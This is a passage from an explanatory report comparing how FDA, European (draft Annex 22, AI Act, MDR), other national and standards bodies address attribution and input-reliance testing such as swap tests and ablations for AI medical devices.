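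The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. There is a case for this when the uncertainty concerns rare harms or changing patient populations, which only wide use can reveal. The case is much weaker when the uncertainty is about which inputs a model relies on, because a developer can run a swap test before any patient is exposed to the device, using only existing images and computing time. Lenz adds that, in her experience, the agency's device centre has been reluctant to accept this trade even where its guidance allows it.

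Monitoring still matters because many devices will run on a foundation model that another company can update. An update could change how much the device relies on the image without changing its accuracy. FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and respond to such changes. It also proposes voluntary files through which foundation model developers could give the agency information about their models, though device manufacturers would still have to evaluate the finished product. This division of responsibility makes sense for image use, since one line of text about attachments changed how models responded to a missing image. A simple check would be to repeat a fixed set of swaps after every update.

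Binding rules, if they come, are probably some way off. Covington notes that FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance followed years later. In the meantime, FDA authorised devices with pre-agreed plans for changes before it had issued guidance on such plans, and these precedents shaped policy. Tests of image use could become a requirement in the same way. If the developer of the first vision-language device submits a swap test, and FDA writes it into the special controls for that category, developers of later devices in the category will have to submit one too.

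## What European and international rules ask for

None of the FDA's special controls for sepsis software mentions attribution. A draft European rule names specific attribution methods, but it applies to factories that make medicines. The draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, went out for consultation in July 2025 as an addition to the EU's rules of good manufacturing practice (GMP). PIC/S, an international association of the authorities that inspect drug makers, worked on it with inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), while the FDA and Britain's regulator observed, according to Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*. Factories outside the EU that export to it would also have to follow the rule.

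### A draft rule that names SHAP

The annex applies where a model's output directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity, for example in a camera system that photographs filled vials and rejects the cracked ones. Its section on explainability has two steps.

1. During testing, the system records the features that contributed to a classification or decision. "Where applicable", the company uses SHAP, heat maps or LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the real model's outputs around one case.
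2. Someone reviews these features before the company approves the test results, to make sure that the model decides on "relevant and appropriate features".

The second step addresses a problem that accuracy can't reveal. A model that checks vials for cracks could score well by detecting brightness if most of the cracked vials in its training data came from a production line with a brighter lamp. The annex also tells companies to divide their test data into subgroups where applicable, for instance by site or equipment, which would help expose such a shortcut.

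But the draft doesn't require anyone to test the attribution method. A crack has sharp edges, so a method that mostly traces edges will highlight it whatever the model uses, and the reviewer will be satisfied. Suppose the model rejects 190 of 200 cracked vials, and the heat map marks the crack in all 190. The company then covers each crack in the image with a plain patch, and only 60 of the rejections change. A patch of the same size elsewhere changes 10. The crack matters, but the model still rejects 130 vials when it is covered, which the heat maps didn't show. The lamp or some other damage to the same vials might explain those rejections.

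A factory can settle this better than a hospital can. Staff can photograph an intact vial, crack it and photograph it again under the same lamp. This gives them two real photographs that come close to the before-and-after pair nobody can obtain from a patient. The draft advises against test data made with generative AI and says any use of it should be fully justified, so a company that erased cracks by inpainting would have to justify that method.

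Companies must also approve acceptance criteria before testing starts. The draft discusses these only for performance measures such as sensitivity and specificity, but a company could add a criterion for reliance, such as the minimum share of rejections that must change when the company covers the crack. Otherwise, approval depends on whether a reviewer finds the maps plausible.

The annex covers only deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same input. This condition applies to the model, not its explanation, so SHAP values estimated by sampling could still differ between runs.

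### Limits and status of the draft

The draft annex does not cover a hospital's scan reader. Within manufacturing, it covers only static models, which do not learn during use, and it asks for attributions only during testing. It also says that companies should not use generative AI or large language models in critical applications.

That ban may not last. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the consultation suggested support for allowing such models, and the agency held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to ask experts what safeguards could make them acceptable. GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations ongoing changes and what lies ahead* reports that many respondents preferred a risk-based approach to banning particular technologies.

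The draft still has no legal force. Drapeau found no final version on 11 August 2026 and cites an EMA plan to send one to the European Commission in the last quarter of the year. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a software vendor's guide updated on 19 October, still describes the text as a consultation draft.

EMA's published questions for the workshop cover safeguards, human oversight and models that change over time, but not feature attribution, so the explainability section could stay as it is while the range of permitted models grows. Drapeau argues that the section would fit generative models badly, because a language model asked for its reasons just produces more output, which may not describe how it reached the decision. That is a good objection to written explanations, but it doesn't apply to ablation or swaps, because an auditor can change an input to the model and check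 whether the answer changes, repeating each prompt many times if the answers vary. A rule that required this evidence would therefore suit new kinds of model better than one that lists today's attribution methods.

### When the AI Act starts to apply to medical devices

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers clinical software. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the Act as in force, but its main duties for medical devices, which apply to "high-risk" systems, haven't started yet. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires a check by a *notified body*, an independent organisation authorised by a member state to assess products. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* notes that only a narrow group of devices may not be high-risk, such as certain class I devices that manufacturers can certify themselves.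 Software that interprets scans for diagnosis will nearly always be high-risk.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start date for these devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. For high-risk systems in Annex III, a separate list of sensitive uses, the date is 2 December 2027. That list includes software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. A manufacturer whose device is on both lists would be safer planning for the earlier date.

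If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a device before the start date, it can go on selling the same model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. In 2032, a private clinic could therefore buy a scan reader whose maker never had to meet the Act's requirements. This exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals.

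#### Two laws, one assessment

Medical devices must also comply with the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). It requires software to perform repeatably, reliably and as intended, but has no provision on explaining an output. The AI Act lists product laws such as the MDR in two sections of its Annex I. Its requirements apply directly to products under Section A. Only a few of its articles apply to products under Section B, and most requirements have to be introduced through the product's own law.

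Taylor Wessing reports that the European Parliament had proposed moving the MDR to Section B. *AI Act deal lands* (2026), a statement by the industry association MedTech Europe, shows that manufacturers had also wanted AI rules for devices to work through device law alone. But the Omnibus moved only machinery, so medical devices remain in Section A and the basic relation between the two laws hasn't changed.

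Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer in practice goes through one assessment, which follows the MDR's procedure and includes the AI Act's requirements. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, points out in its statement *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that Question 27 of MDCG 2025-6, the official guidance on the two laws, already described this. The guidance, which comes from the EU's device authorities and its AI Board, isn't binding and predates the Omnibus, so the current dates are those in the amended Act.

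Team-NB also says that keeping devices in Section A does not change what developers must show, because the same requirements would otherwise have moved into the MDR. That is true only if the wording would have stayed the same, since looser transparency articles might have required less evidence about a model's inputs.

By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must adopt rules specifying where the AI Act's requirements can be relaxed because product law already gives equal or better protection. The requirements that could be relaxed include those on transparency, human oversight and technical documentation. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) doesn't deal with explanations, so it would be hard to argue that it already protects patients as well as the AI Act does on that point.

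The other route is a revision of the MDR, which the Commission proposed on 16 December 2025. The proposal would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws, as the UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* explains. On 3 December 2026, the Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that appear in both laws and asked the Commission for rules tailored to AI devices, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. This is a negotiating position, so the law has not changed yet.

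### What evidence would satisfy the AI Act

The Omnibus did not change the 2024 wording of Articles 13, 14 and 86 or Annex IV. None of them mentions SHAP, ablation or any other method.

Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The deployer is usually a hospital. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output". A manufacturer might meet this requirement with a SHAP chart and a paragraph on how to read it, but a table showing how accuracy changes when each input is missing would be more useful to a hospital. A manufacturer that supplies SHAP values should state which patients it used as the reference.

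Article 14 requires a design that enables the people overseeing the system to "correctly interpret" its output and to stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. A survey in which clinicians say they understand the screen is weak evidence that the design achieves this. The manufacturer could instead show clinicians a mixture of cases, including some where the model followed a patient history that contradicted the scan, and measure how often they overrule the model. Judging by Jin and colleagues' results, heat maps alone probably wouldn't help them much.

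Article 15 offers a firmer basis for an ablation, although it is about robustness and doesn't mention explanations. It requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies". An image that fails to upload is such a fault. To show resilience to it, the manufacturer of a vision-language device would almost certainly have to run the device with no image and count how often it still describes one.

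Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe the system's general logic and design choices, including "the relevance of the different parameters". Engineers use "parameters" to mean a model's internal weights, of which there may be billions, so the phrase makes more sense if it refers to inputs. On that reading, ablations and swaps on the finished model would provide this information directly, while accuracies from retrained models would not. The results would go in the section on testing procedures, metrics and signed test reports, which the annex also requires.

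But hospitals may never see that file, because the manufacturer prepares it for notified bodies and authorities, and the Act doesn't oblige anyone to publish it. The Omnibus also lets smaller companies supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which might leave little room for details such as the choice of substitute input.

The amount of evidence a notified body demands will probably depend on *harmonised standards*, which are technical standards that the EU cites in its Official Journal. A manufacturer that follows one can presume it meets the matching requirement. The EU gave the late arrival of these standards as one reason for postponing the start date. If a standard on transparency specified a swap test, most manufacturers would run one, even though the Act doesn't mention it.

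#### The right to an explanation

Article 86, the part of the Act that sounds closest to attribution, gives some people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision about them. Most medical devices fall outside it because it covers only systems on the Annex III list, and only decisions that have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. A patient whose chest X-ray was misread by a model has no claim under this article, but one given low priority by emergency triage software might. Even then, the right probably has little effect until the high-risk rules for that list begin in December 2027.

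The duty falls on the hospital, which didn't build the model and may have no way to examine it. To answer this patient's question, the hospital would need to know what happened in the individual case, for example whether the priority would have been higher if the software had received the missing blood pressure reading. A chart of average shares over 5,000 patients wouldn't show this. The hospital could find out by entering the reading and running the software again, if its contract and the software allow this.

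### Regulators outside the EU

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which national regulators coordinate their rules, published ten principles of good machine learning practice in January 2025. They build on a 2021 list from the US, Canadian and British regulators. Under the principles, developers should test devices in clinically relevant conditions and give users clear information. The 2021 version says that developers should consider "potential confounding factors" when testing. Matching the test images on such factors, as Badgeley and colleagues did, would be a sensible way to do this. Neither list is binding, and neither sets a test or a pass mark for a model's reliance on particular inputs.

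The United Kingdom regulates medical software under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which don't deal with attribution. In 2022, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) planned work on interpretability under the name Project Glass Box. In 2024, it signed the joint transparency principles with the FDA and Health Canada.

The MHRA's latest publications are mainly about when a product counts as a medical device, what its stated purpose is and how to manage it over its lifetime, rather than which inputs a model relies on. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the MHRA issued guidance on software that listens to consultations and updated its guidance on digital mental health tools. It also released results from the AI Airlock, a programme that explores regulatory problems with AI devices. A product's stated purpose still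 matters for reliance because it determines which evidence the model is supposed to use.

Health Canada's 2025 guidance on applications to sell devices that use machine learning is more specific. It covers the data, the device's performance and the management of risks such as bias and excessive trust in the output. An applicant could submit a test that removes or swaps an input as evidence on any of these. The guidance doesn't have the force of law, so manufacturers can justify a different approach.

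### Standards and reporting checklists

Technical standards describe methods that a company may adopt. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a late draft of TS 6254, a technical specification on explaining AI systems of all kinds. According to AI Standards Hub's *Objectives and approaches for explainability of ML models and AI systems*, it is meant to describe explanation methods and give guidance on which ones suit the aims of different groups, such as users and policy makers. A manufacturer could cite it to justify its choice of method, but would still have to show that the method is faithful to its own model.

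Reporting checklists set out what researchers should include in a publication. TRIPOD+AI (2024), a 27-item checklist for studies of clinical prediction models, has no separate item on attribution. However, it says researchers should explain how users should handle poor-quality or unavailable input data. Auditors need this information to choose a realistic substitute for a removed input. Researchers should also describe the model in enough detail for other people to run it and do their own ablations.

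CLAIM, a 2020 checklist for AI in medical imaging, updated in 2024, comes closer to what an auditor wants. It asks authors to describe their explanation methods, such as saliency maps, and "how they were validated". This goes further than draft Annex 22, which asks a company to review the features but not to validate the method that found them. However, a checklist only covers what a paper reports, so an author can comply by admitting that nobody validated the maps. Neither checklist is law, although a journal can make one a condition of publication.

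### The documents compared

| Document | Legal force | Scope | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIC/S's draft Annex 22 | None yet | Fixed, deterministic models in critical drug manufacturing | A record of contributing features, with SHAP, LIME or heat maps where applicable, and a review before approval |
| AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 and Annex IV | Binding, for devices from 2 August 2028 | Devices that need a notified body, with exemptions for older models | Interpretable output, resilience to faults and documented tests, with no attribution method named |
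| AI Act, Article 86 | Binding | Significant decisions based on most Annex III systems | An explanation of the system's role, on request |
| Medical Device Regulation | Binding now | Medical devices in the EU | Repeatable and reliable performance, with nothing on attribution |
| MDCG 2025-6 | Guidance | Devices under both EU laws | One assessment for both laws |
| FDA special controls for sepsis software | Binding in the US | One type of device | Tests with perturbed and missing inputs, but none of attributions |
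| IMDRF principles | Voluntary | Devices that use machine learning | Clinically relevant testing and clear information for users |
| UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Binding in the UK | Medical devices | Nothing on attribution |
| Health Canada guidance | Guidance | Devices that use machine learning | Evidence on data, performance and risks |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Voluntary | AI systems of all kinds | No set evidence, only guidance on choosing explanation methods |
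| TRIPOD+AI | Checklist | Studies of prediction models | How to handle unavailable inputs, with no separate item on attribution |
| CLAIM | Checklist | Studies of AI in medical imaging | The explanation methods and how the authors validated them |
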